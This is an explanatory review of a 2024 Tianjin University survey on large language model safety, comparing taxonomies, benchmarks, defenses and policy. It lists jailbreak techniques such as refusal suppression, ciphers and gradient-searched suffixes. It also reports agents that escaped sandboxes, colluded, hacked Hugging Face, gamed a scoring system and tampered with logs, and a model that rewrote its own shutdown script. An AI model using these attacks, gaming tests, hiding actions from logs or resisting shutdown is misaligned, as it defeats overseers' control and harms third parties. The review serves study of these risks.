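# "Large Language Model Safety: A Holistic Survey" (Tianjin University, 2024)

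## What the survey is and how it divides the subject

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. It gives a whole text $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the probability

$$P(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

and it writes by choosing one token at a time from these conditional probabilities. Nothing in that objective separates a public fact from a private one, or a chemistry lesson from a recipe for poison. Developers therefore train the model further, on sample answers and on human ratings of its answers, so that it helps with most requests and refuses some. Research on LLM safety deals with the failures that remain after this training, and with the harm people can do using a model that works exactly as intended. It also deals with the possibility that a model might act on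 goals of its own.

Dan Shi, Tianhao Shen, Deyi Xiong and ten colleagues at Tianjin University posted *Large Language Model Safety: A Holistic Survey* as a preprint on 23 December 2024. The body runs to about 94 pages, and the group put a companion list of papers on GitHub. The preprint's public record lists no revision or journal reference. The survey therefore describes the field as of late 2024, and what it reports about the limits of models is now out of date.

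Xiong directs the university's natural language processing laboratory. According to the TJUNLP Lab, Xiong worked at the Institute for Infocomm Research in Singapore and then at Soochow University before coming to Tianjin, and specializes in machine translation, dialogue, text generation and question answering. That background probably partly explains why the survey covers training methods and test sets at length but includes little on the software around a model.

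### Safety as against security

Shi and colleagues use "safety" for developing and using models responsibly to avoid harm, and "security" for protecting a system from outside threats such as hacking. This distinction is hard to apply consistently. Someone who writes a prompt to trick a chatbot into giving weapon instructions would ordinarily count as an outside attacker, yet such attacks make up one of the survey's four risk areas. Breaking into a server to copy the model counts as hacking and falls outside the survey's scope. One could clarify the distinction by treating an attack as a safety matter if it works through the model's own inputs or training and makes the model behave badly. Shi and colleagues don't state this rule, and they don't quite follow it, since their chapter on agents includes, under privacy, a hacked robot that opens the door to intruders.

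Others define safety differently. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, uses "safety" for unwanted behavior such as biased or invented answers, and "security" for adversarial threats and misuse. Under those definitions, two of the Tianjin survey's four risk areas would mostly count as security. Neither usage is wrong, but anyone comparing two "safety" reviews needs to know which one each uses.

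### The eight areas

The survey has four main risk areas and four related ones.

| Group | Area | Subdivisions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Value misalignment | Social bias; privacy; toxicity; ethics and morality |
| Risk | Robustness to attack | Jailbreaking; red teaming; defense |
| Risk | Misuse | Weaponization; misinformation campaigns; deepfakes |
| Risk | Autonomous AI risks | Instrumental goals; goal misalignment; deception; situational awareness |
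| Related | Agent safety | Language agents; embodied agents |
| Related | Interpretability | Understanding capabilities; safety auditing; alignment with human values; risks of the research itself |
| Related | Company practice | Roadmaps of fourteen developers; work of research institutes |
| Related | Governance | Proposals; policies; long-term visions |

The survey uses **value misalignment** to mean outputs that depart from human ethical standards and social norms. In this area, social bias includes stereotypes and uneven performance, such as handling African American English worse than standard American English. Privacy in the narrow sense covers names, phone numbers and other identifying details. In the broad sense, the owner of the information decides who may see it, so a chat between two friends is private even if it contains no such details. Toxicity is overt hostility, so even an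 accurate answer counts if its tone is abusive. The survey offers no definition of its own for ethics and morality. It notes that the definition is disputed and that researchers tend to use their own, often starting from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into a small set of basic types. Most of the evidence on value misalignment comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule.

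**Robustness to attack** concerns how well a model keeps to its safety training when somebody tries to break it. A jailbreak is an input built to draw out an answer that the model would normally refuse. In a black-box jailbreak the attacker has only the chat window or a programming interface, and the survey lists nine types:

- goal hijacking, which appends an instruction that overrides the original one;
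- few-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers for the model to continue;
- refusal suppression, which forbids the words a refusal would need;
- hiding the request in computer code;
- setting it in a fictional scenario;
- giving the model a role to play;
- splitting it into innocent-looking parts;
- translating it into a language with little training data;
- putting it into cipher.

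A white-box attacker also has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can search for an attack mathematically. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds a suffix $s$ to a forbidden question $x$ and looks for the suffix tokens that maximize $\log P(a\mid x,s)$, where $a$ is the harmful answer. Trying every token would take far too long, so the method uses the gradient of this quantity to estimate which replacements would raise it most, swaps a token, and repeats. The suffixes usually look like gibberish, and some also work on models whose weights the attacker has never seen.

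Red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before release. The survey puts it in a separate subdivision from jailbreaking, though both subdivisions include Greedy Coordinate Gradient and PAIR, a method in which one LLM refines attacks on another. Red teaming and jailbreaking differ in who carries out the attacks and why. Defenses are either external safeguards, such as filters on prompts and answers, or internal protection, which changes the model itself, mostly by further training.

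The survey limits its chapter on **misuse** to catastrophic cases, which could affect tens of thousands of people or seriously damage social and political stability. Not everything in the chapter meets that definition. One of the main examples under deepfakes is fake pornography of actresses, which severely harms particular people but isn't a catastrophe in this sense.

**Autonomous AI risks** come from a system that pursues goals of its own. Instrumental goals are intermediate aims that would help with almost any final aim, such as gaining power, improving oneself or avoiding shutdown. Goal misalignment covers goal drift, where the system's objective changes over time, and proxy gaming, where it maximizes a measurable stand-in for the intended goal and misses the goal itself. The list also includes situational awareness, although this is an ability and the other entries are goals or behaviors.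 The survey defines it broadly, as understanding one's environment, and treats both having it and lacking it as dangerous. The 2023 paper it cites for the term, by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, uses a narrower definition, which is a model's knowledge that it is a model and whether it is being tested or in real use. The narrower sense is the one that matters for oversight, because a model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test ends.

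This area uses two kinds of test. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, usually by giving it a task. Tendency evaluations measure what it is inclined to do, and in 2024 they mostly consisted of questions. "Large Language Model Safety" acknowledges that these questionnaires assume honest answers, which is a problem because the chapter is about deception.

The related areas include agents and interpretability. An agent is a model that has tools and is free to act over many steps. A language agent works through software, while an embodied agent usually has a robot body. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings in terms that people can understand.

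### One leak, several chapters

Suppose a user asks a hospital's chatbot to play a retired nurse who loves to gossip about former patients, and in that role the chatbot gives out a patient's home address. Which of the survey's categories does this belong to?

A role-play prompt that gets a model to reveal personal data causes a privacy failure, which the survey covers under value misalignment. It attributes such leaks to personal data in the training text, some of which the model memorizes. The suggested remedies are removing identifying details, deleting duplicate documents to reduce memorization, adding noise during training, or making the finished model "unlearn" the information. The prompt is also a jailbreak, which the survey defines to include getting answers that violate someone's privacy. The chapter that covers jailbreaking recommends input and output filters and training on adversarial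 prompts, so a reader who consults only one of the two chapters will miss the remedies in the other.

If the user is a stalker, disclosing the address could also be called misuse, but the survey's misuse chapter doesn't cover it. One address is far below the chapter's threshold for scale. Stealing a hundred thousand addresses might meet that threshold, but it still isn't weaponization, misinformation or a deepfake. If the chatbot found the address by querying the hospital's database, it was acting as an agent, and the address may never have been in the training data. In that case, deduplication and unlearning would not help. Restricting the agent's tools and permissions would, and the survey covers that measure in its chapter on agents.

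The survey's headings divide the subject by different criteria. Privacy refers to a harm, jailbreaking to a method, and misuse to someone's intention. The resulting overlap is tolerable in a reading guide, but it means readers can't add up the areas or tell from the survey which risk is largest, and it makes gaps hard to notice.

The survey's biggest gap is plain error. A chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose, in a friendly tone and with no attacker involved, has no obvious place among the four risk areas. The section on misinformation is about deliberate campaigns. The nearest entry, "unintentional deception", covers outputs that mislead through mistakes or flawed reasoning, but it is in the chapter on autonomous AI, where few people worried about made-up medical facts would think to look. By contrast, *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems*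 (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats made-up facts, usually called hallucinations, as one of the main risks of the language model itself and traces their causes, from gaps in the training data to the randomness in how a model picks its next word.

### How the authors chose their sources

Shi and colleagues searched twelve conferences and the preprint server arXiv by keyword. They added papers on policy and technical reports from five AI companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They cite a survey published five months earlier, *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (Chua, Li and colleagues, 2024). That survey had listed the same five companies and the same twelve conferences, plus one more conference.

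The twelve conferences searched are mainly on language processing and general AI. ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, is missing, and so are the main computer security conferences, where much of the work on extracting training data has appeared. The survey still cites papers from ICLR, USENIX Security and NDSS, presumably found through arXiv or other papers' references, so its coverage extends beyond the conferences where the search started.

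*Large Language Model Safety: A Holistic Survey* reports no count of the papers screened, no rules for leaving papers out and no grading of quality. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) describes a modest screening procedure that takes some effort but no special resources. Two authors independently screened titles and abstracts, required a substantive technical contribution, excluded short position pieces, and settled disagreements by discussion.

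This absence shows in the citations. On self-preservation, the tendency of a system to avoid being switched off, the Tianjin survey cites "The Challenges of AI Preservation", a four-page article by Meredith Broussard in *The American Historical Review*. That article is about preservation in the archivist's sense, a problem for future historians. A keyword search would find such a paper, and a second reader with an exclusion rule would probably have removed it. Elsewhere, the survey cites a Fox News story to support its definition of deepfakes. It doesn't indicate how far readers can rely on any one citation.

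The survey gives no count of what its search found, which matters more for some claims than for others. "Attackers can get past safety training with a cipher" needs only one sound experiment, which the survey cites. Claims about the whole field need broader evidence. The survey says that work on defenses concentrates too much on stopping attacks and neglects the resulting loss of usefulness, and that research on evaluating misuse was still at an early stage. Both claims may well have been right in 2024, but without a count they rest on the impressions of thirteen well-read authors.

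### Other ways to cut the subject

Shi and colleagues present their scheme as broader than three earlier ones, but the comparison is not always fair. They write that Cui and colleagues leave out robustness to attack, but Cui and colleagues describe prompt injection, single-step and multi-step jailbreaks (including role play), data poisoning, and attacks that extract a model or its training data.

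The main difference is that Cui and colleagues divide the subject by the parts of a working system: the input module, the language model, the toolchain used to build and run it, and the output module. Under these they place 12 risks and 44 narrower topics. They trace their opening example, a privacy leak, to three modules and propose a repair for each: hardening the input against adversarial prompts, training the model with privacy protection, and fixing the vulnerable tools. This division is far more useful to the hospital's engineers than the Tianjin survey's. It also covers failures unrelated to the model's behavior, such as the bug in an open-source database library through which ChatGPT exposed users' chat histories. It works less well when every module functions correctly and the harm happens after the output, as when a propagandist uses a model to write a fluent article.

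Chua and colleagues also divide the subject by component, with headings for data, model, prompts, alignment and "safety at scale". The last of these includes the problem of supervising systems whose work humans can no longer check. Copyright has its own entry, unlike in the Tianjin taxonomy. They openly disagree with the kind of breadth that Shi and colleagues aim for. In their view, much of the literature strays into existential risk, ethics and government policy, and neglects how the models work technically. The hospital leak would still fall under at least two headings, data privacy and prompting, but both concern something a developer can change.

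The first version of the survey by Chen and colleagues divided the field into trustworthy, responsible and safe AI. A later revision renamed the third part "ecosystemic safe AI". Trustworthy systems work as intended and withstand attack; responsible ones are fair, transparent and respectful of privacy. The ecosystemic part covers value alignment, disinformation, the provenance of content and misuse. Its best feature is its attention to supply chains, for which the Tianjin scheme has no heading. Thousands of products may be built on one open model, and a flaw in that model reaches all of them. The weakness of the three-part scheme is that its categories are virtues, which overlap even more than harms do. Surveys in this field also tend to look the most complete when their own authors choose the criteria. Chen and colleagues include a table that scores surveys on their three qualities, and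 only their own earns all three marks.

A survey can also sort risks by stage in a model's life: data collection, pre-training, fine-tuning, later editing, and deployment. This shows when someone could have intervened and how much effort it would have taken, since filtering data before training is different work from patching a finished product. Shi and colleagues arrange remedies this way in their chapters on bias and privacy. As the main structure, it would scatter the discussion of each harm across the whole survey, and it would be little help in covering malicious users or governments that fail to regulate.

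*Safety at Scale* (Ma, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject by type of model, with separate chapters for vision models, language models, two families that combine vision and language, diffusion models (which generate images and video) and agents. A reader who runs one kind of system can go straight to the attacks on it, but a reader interested in a single harm, such as loss of privacy, has to search several chapters. Dividing by model type also makes it easier to see a slip in the Tianjin survey, which discusses deepfakes as something that "state-of-the-art LLMs" can produce and includes Midjourney and Stable Diffusion among its examples. Those are image generators, and Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, so advice about training or filtering a language model can't be assumed to apply to them.

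None of these other schemes gives a top-level heading to systems that pursue their own goals. The Tianjin survey gives the subject a full chapter alongside bias and jailbreaks, so readers looking for one of these topics will at least come across the others.

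## What kinds of evidence stand behind the four risks

The survey's chapters on the four risk areas draw on different kinds of evidence. Researchers mostly study value misalignment using test questions with fixed answers, and they measure robustness by counting successful attacks. Work on misuse includes simulations and experiments with human readers. The chapter on autonomous AI relies mainly on argument, but it also uses models' answers to questionnaires about what they would do.

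### Multiple-choice tests of values

Yu, Leng and colleagues (2024) wrote the answer key for *CMoralEval*, a benchmark for moral judgment in Chinese society. Several of them, including Xiong, work at Tianjin University. They started from 833 episodes of a Chinese television program on law and ethics and 229 examples of moral breakdown from newspapers and academic papers. With help from ChatGPT, annotators turned this material into short scenes and gave each scene three possible actions. One is acceptable, one breaks a moral principle, and one simply continues the story. The test has 30,388 questions, including 15,424 dilemmas.

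CMoralEval's answer key uses five principles: goodness, filial piety, ritual, diligence and innovation. An action that breaks any of them is wrong. Yu and colleagues give the example of a delivery rider who stops to save a drowning person. The rider fails to deliver on time but breaks none of the five principles, so the rescue can't serve as the wrong answer. The rule works well for easy cases, but when two principles conflict, it makes both choices wrong. People usually mean such a conflict when they talk about a dilemma, whereas each "dilemma" in CMoralEval has one right answer and a good excuse for choosing another.

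Yu and colleagues tested 26 open Chinese models, the largest with 34 billion parameters, and took the option with the highest probability as each model's answer. Each scene has four versions, in which the model answers as a participant or a bystander and picks the most or least appropriate action. Most models scored close to one third, the score expected from guessing. Few answered matching versions consistently, but this adds little to the evidence from the low scores, because a model that guesses gets both questions in a pair right only one time in nine.

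A model could score near chance because it lacks moral knowledge or because it can't handle a three-way question about a paragraph of Chinese, and the test doesn't separate the two. *Large Language Model Safety* cites the study as evidence that moral reasoning gets much worse in dilemmas. The models did better on the plain scenes, but most had little room to get worse. A high score would also be ambiguous, because a model can recognize the approved action without taking it. We can't infer anything about current models from these results, and because the questions have been on GitHub since 2024, a newer model might do well partly from memory.

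### Counting successful attacks

Tests of robustness usually report an attack success rate (ASR). The tester applies an attack to $N$ harmful requests $x_i$, collects the answers $y_i$, and computes

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(x_i,y_i)$$

where the judge $J$ returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. The cheapest judge searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal and counts a success if it finds none. Gibberish then counts as a success, and so does a harmless answer on some other subject. The method also errs in the other direction when a model apologizes and then complies.

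The survey warns about false successes, but it treats keyword matching as part of the rate's definition rather than as one choice of $J$. Some of the studies it cites use GPT-4 to check that an answer is both unsafe and relevant. That is an improvement, but a model used as a judge also makes mistakes, and rates from different judges aren't comparable. The problem remained after the survey was published. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, refers to a "methodological crisis in automated evaluation". Its results also show why a single rate is weak evidence of how well a defense works. On Vicuna-7b, a small open model, one defense held one attack to a 1% success rate but let another succeed 69% of the time.

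Even with a perfect judge, ASR doesn't show whether a model still answers harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero and is useless. *LLM Improvement for Jailbreak Defense* therefore compares defenses as one would compare binary classifiers, such as medical tests. ASR is the share of harmful requests that the defense misses, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly rejects.

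*The Art of Defending* (Varshney, Dolin and colleagues, 2023) measured both safety and excessive refusal on a collection of safe and unsafe prompts. Self-checking, where the model itself judges whether a request or an answer is harmful, made models safer but also made them refuse harmless requests extremely often. The survey reports this result but omits a more encouraging one from the same study. When the prompt contained a safety instruction and examples of both safe and unsafe requests, models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests, so making a model safer doesn't have to make it less useful.

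Besides causing refusals, defenses can make models worse at answering ordinary questions. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measures this effect. A Llama model with no defense got 48% on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style benchmark. With Intention Analysis, which makes the model work out the user's purpose before it answers, the score fell to 11%. The survey's section on ethics presents Intention Analysis as a robust defense and doesn't mention any such loss of accuracy.

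Llama Guard, a separate model that filters prompts and answers, left the mathematics score at 48% but cut the health score from 53% to 15% and the law score from 31% to 9%. This is probably because questions about illness and crime resemble the ones the filter should block. A perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable, barely lowered the scores. It can catch gibberish suffixes, but a fluent attack can get past it. A hospital choosing between these defenses would need to test them on medical questions, since an average over all subjects could hide a large drop in the health score.

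### Human readers and simulated governments

The survey's chapter on misuse cites experiments on whether people can recognize machine-written text. *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) used 220 tweets on eleven subjects, such as vaccines and climate change. Twitter users wrote half of them, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote the other half. Each half contained equal numbers of true and false tweets. The 697 participants judged whether a tweet was true and whether a person had written it.

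Participants labeled 63% of the human tweets and 63% of GPT-3's tweets as human, so they did no better than chance at telling them apart. They correctly identified 92% of the false human tweets and 89% of the false GPT-3 tweets, a small but statistically significant difference. The gap was larger for true tweets and went the other way, with participants recognizing 84% of GPT-3's as true but only 72% of the human ones. The survey reports that GPT-3 can write more convincing falsehoods, but it omits that GPT-3 had a larger advantage when its tweets were true.

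An experiment like this can show that readers fail to recognize machine-written tweets, but not that a false tweet changes what they believe or do. Participants in a quiz about disinformation are also presumably more alert than someone scrolling through a feed. GPT-3 produced disinformation in 80 of 102 attempts, and participants saw only tweets from the successful attempts. The experiment tested one early model, and a campaign today would use a much stronger one.

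For military uses, the survey cites a simulation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each govern an invented nation for fourteen simulated days. Each day a nation chose from 27 actions, from peace talks and trade agreements to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. In the prompts, Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions had real-world consequences and didn't mention a simulation. They tested five models in three opening scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. The table shows the share of all actions that were escalatory in the neutral scenario, which had no prior attack.

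| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.02% | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.74% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.84% | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 11.60% | 5.65% | 7.08% |

GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the later training in safety and instruction-following. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 used no nuclear weapons in any of the three scenarios. According to the survey, the agents "frequently" chose escalation, "even to the deployment of nuclear weapons", but it omits Rivera and colleagues' qualifier that nuclear deployment happened "in rare cases".

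Rivera and colleagues also scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. The average score rose over the fourteen days in every condition, though most of the increases weren't statistically significant. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral scenario. It is unclear how far these results carry over to a real ministry. Some of the invented nations were instructed to overturn the existing world order, so part of the conflict came from those instructions. No human players took part in the same game, so the study can't show whether officials would have done better. Rivera and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

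The study also fits awkwardly under misuse, because nobody in the simulation wanted a war. The failure came from how the models behaved once they had authority, which is closer to the subject of the survey's chapter on agents. Still, a government that lets a model make diplomatic decisions may be reckless, and the survey's definition of misuse includes "inappropriate" uses.

The survey's definition of catastrophic misuse covers misinformation and deepfakes, since it includes serious harm to political stability and gives "a marked deterioration in the quality of public discourse" as an example. Both could become catastrophic, but the chapter documents harm on a smaller scale. Its evidence on misinformation includes experiments on individual readers, a Twitter botnet, and a rise in machine-written articles on small news sites after the release of ChatGPT. These show that people can produce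 convincing text cheaply, and that some do, but they don't measure damage to a political system. For deepfakes, the chapter names politicians who have appeared in fabricated videos, but no case in which such a video changed an election result or caused a riot.

### Arguments and questionnaires about autonomous AI

The survey has the least direct evidence for its fourth risk, instrumental goals. The case for expecting them rests on reasoning that predates LLMs. Suppose a system chooses the plan most likely to achieve its goal. It can usually do more toward that goal if it keeps running and has more money and computing power. For most goals, then, the best plan includes staying on and gaining resources, even if nobody asked for either. The argument assumes that the system has a stable goal, plans far enough ahead, and follows no rule that outweighs the gain. It gives a reason to expect such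 behavior but doesn't show how often it will occur.

The survey names Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Gary Marcus, Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni as people who think these fears are overblown. It says they see AI systems as narrow tools under human control, with serious limits in understanding and reasoning, and would rather focus on present problems such as bias. One can make a stronger case than the survey does. A language model learns to continue text, and that text includes many stories about machines that want power. If the model outputs a claim that it wants power, it may only be continuing a familiar story. A system that fails at long tasks also can't carry out a dangerous plan, whatever it outputs. The evidence in 2024 partly supported this view, since the survey reports that agents could complete only simple tasks.

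However, the survey cites 2016 articles by Ng and Etzioni and a 2017 article by Brooks under the heading "Current Views". All three articles came out before GPT-2, so they can't be judgments about LLM agents, and they don't show what Ng, Etzioni and Brooks think in 2026.

A model that could carry out a dangerous plan might still not be inclined to, so the survey also looks at tendency evaluations. Shi and Xiong (2024), in *CRiskEval*, built one in Chinese with 14,888 questions about matters such as resisting shutdown, seeking power and working with other AI systems. They translated some of the questions from a set by Anthropic and generated others with GPT-3.5, and people then reviewed them. Each question has four answers, which annotators graded as safe, neutral, moderately hazardous or extremely hazardous. If $N_1,\dots,N_4$ are the numbers of answers a model gives at each level, from safe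 to extremely hazardous, the overall score simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CRI}=\frac{0\,N_1+25\,N_2+75\,N_3+100\,N_4}{N_1+N_2+N_3+N_4}.$$

A model that always picks the safe answer scores 0, and one that picks at random scores about 50. The worst of the 17 models, Qwen1.5-1.8B, scored 50.87. It was the smallest model in its family, so its answers may reflect poor understanding of the questions more than a tendency to seek power. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, scored 23.95, just below the 25 a model would get by choosing the neutral answer every time.

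Two of the paper's headline claims need qualifying. Shi and Xiong report in the abstract that most models have a weighted risk tendency above 40%, but only seven of the 17 have a weighted score above 40. The claim does hold for the unweighted share of hazardous answers, which exceeds 40% in twelve models. They also conclude from five Qwen1.5 models that risk rises with model size, but the scores of those models fall from 50.87 at 1.8 billion parameters to 34.13 at 14 billion, then rise to 37.22 at 72 billion. In the two other families with models of different sizes, Yi and Baichuan2, the larger model scored lower.

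The question format also affects the answers. On questions about survival, Qwen1.5-14B gave the risky answer 39% of the time when it could answer only yes or no. With four options, it chose one of the two hazardous answers 28% of the time. A tendency that changes this much with the format is a weak basis for predicting behavior, though Shi and Xiong reasonably take such shifts as a sign that four options capture more detail.

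A deeper problem is that the test assumes models answer honestly, as both the survey and Shi and Xiong acknowledge. The safe answer is usually easy to recognize, so a capable model hiding a dangerous goal could score close to 0, while a small, harmless model that could barely parse the questions would score close to 50. The test would then rank the harmless model as more dangerous. Even an honest answer may not predict what a model does when it has tools and a task.

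### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, examines why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report mainly covers 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact it, but METR states that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions.

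About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated in separate sandboxes communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and they tried to tamper with logs. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had said the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

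The incident best fits what the survey calls proxy gaming, since the agents pursued a score instead of the skill it was meant to measure. The chapter's other concepts also apply. Breaking into Hugging Face was an instrumental goal, tampering with logs was an attempt at deception, and the agents knew they were in a test, which is situational awareness in the narrow sense. Misuse fits poorly because the survey's misuse chapter covers cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help, and here no user set out to attack the company. From Hugging Face's perspective, the incident was hacking, which the survey lists as a security threat.

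Under multi-agent risk, the survey's chapter on agents warns about unstable feedback loops and about competition that makes agents behave antisocially, but in the break-in the danger came from cooperation. CRiskEval included questions on cooperation, both with other AI systems and with copies of the model itself. Models looked safer on these than on any of its other six risk types, with an average score of 15.78, and Shi and Xiong saw "a degree of assurance" in the result. They tested much older models, so the break-in doesn't refute their scores, but it does show that a questionnaire of this kind should give little reassurance.

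The incident is a serious problem for the sceptics' view, because agents that can plan an attack together over several days are neither narrow nor reliably under human control. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Still, a sceptic can fairly point out that the agents were pursuing a test score that people had set for them, and that the findings don't require a lasting desire for power or survival. The setting may also have contributed, since a cybersecurity test presumably rewards finding ways into software. Investigating one incident also can't establish how often agents would do this elsewhere, or which part of their training caused it.

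The practical lesson is the same however that dispute is settled. A developer who looked up the incident in the survey's chapter on autonomous AI would find concepts and tests but no section on mitigation. The chapter on agents does recommend restricting tools and permissions, monitoring agents in real time and keeping activity logs. After July 2026, one would add that agents must not control the logs or the channels through which they can reach one another.

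## Company practice, policy and the survey's place in Chinese research

For *Large Language Model Safety*, Shi and colleagues looked at 18 companies and 11 research institutes and sorted the measures they found into training, evaluation, deployment and guidance. The survey's chapter on company practice relies mainly on documents that developers publish. Outsiders can rarely check actual practice, such as whether a developer keeps its agents away from their own logs.

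### What companies disclose

Training measures include cleaning the data and training the model on human ratings or written principles. Anthropic's principles for Claude 3 drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. For evaluation, OpenAI had more than 50 experts attack GPT-4, and the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, and found that it couldn't do so effectively. Deployment measures include monitoring and filters. For example, Baidu's ERNIE Bot screens the prompt, removes harmful or sensitive words from the draft answer, and rewrites the rest.

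Guidance means policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the dangerous abilities a company will test for and how it will respond. Anthropic's policy includes a safety buffer. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at capability level $C$, and its capability can grow by at most $g$ between tests. The company acts as soon as a test shows a level of at least $C-b$, where the buffer $b$ is at least $g$. A model that has just passed is below $C-b$, so at the next test it will still be below $C-b+g\le C$. Shi and colleagues write that the buffer should be larger than the time between tests, but that compares a capability with a duration, and they presumably mean the growth in capability between tests. The argument works only if the company can bound $g$ in advance and its tests bring out the model's full ability.

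Shi and colleagues conclude that companies with closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, "carry out more comprehensive safety strategies". They also find that some companies publish no technical report on their models, and that some reports cover performance but not safety.

Documents are good evidence of what companies leave unpublished but much weaker evidence of what they "carry out", since a company can test a model thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a policy and ignore it. The contrast between closed and open models also partly reflects how people get access to them. A company that runs a model on its own servers has more measures to describe because it can watch for abuse and suspend accounts, which it can't do for downloaded copies. Companies can still publish safety measures for open models. The survey describes two filters that Meta released with Llama 3, whose weights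 anyone can download, one for prompt attacks and the other for unsafe code.

The survey doesn't name the companies that disclosed nothing. Of the 18 on its list, Microsoft, Inflection AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) never come up in the chapter's discussion. But DeepSeek and Zhipu had both explained their safety practices when they released new models, as the Beijing organization Concordia AI noted in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), published seven months before the survey. These explanations mostly covered training on human feedback and preventing harmful content, with little attention to severe risks.

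The research firm SemiAnalysis later measured disclosure more systematically, examining 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one by launch. The 3.6% figure may exaggerate the problem, because the releases probably include many minor versions and the companies may have tested in private, but nine results by launch in more than five years is still very few.

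For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and DeepSeek got an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still finished above xAI, an American company with a framework, but the institute attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety. The best grade was Anthropic's C+. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they came close to their danger limits, so the pledges in place in 2024 did not accurately predict the companies' later conduct.

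Several Chinese companies have also made joint safety pledges, which they repeated at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai under the China AI Safety and Development Association. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek did not join this second round, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, while compliance elsewhere was patchy.

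The association dates from February 2025 and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its Chinese name translates as "AI Development and Safety Research Network". "Network" is more accurate than "association", because the body links existing institutions. It is not a regulator and can't hold companies to their pledges, but it gives foreign governments and researchers a Chinese body to talk to. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference reports that the association hosted the event's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

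On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek released a 12-page summary of how it manages systemic risk, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A model now needs one approval for DeepSeek's online service and another for the release of its weights. To decide on the weights, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. The comparison makes sense if the concern is how much risk a release adds, since withholding a model does little good when people can already download an equally capable one.

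A test by Concordia AI about a week earlier shows why the two approvals should be separate. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails, and 12% of the time with filters on. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the provider's filters, so the 40% figure is more relevant to an open release. Outside tests like this are more direct evidence of conduct than a policy document is, and Chinese companies can now volunteer for them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a state-affiliated think tank invited companies to submit models for assessment in June and July 2026, with certificates and published results. Since registration is voluntary, the weakest companies may not take part.

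### Rules in the EU, the United States and China

The survey compares three systems of regulation. In its account, the EU imposes binding duties that increase with risk, the United States prefers flexible guidance under an executive order, and China combines central oversight with severe penalties. This is a fair summary of the position in 2023, when most of the cited sources came out, but several details were out of date by December 2024.

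The survey gives the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act as 6% of a company's global turnover, citing a 2023 article. That figure comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The Act as adopted in June 2024 sets the maximum at 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher, and only for prohibited practices. Providers that break the rules for general-purpose models, which include LLMs, face fines of up to 3% or €15 million.

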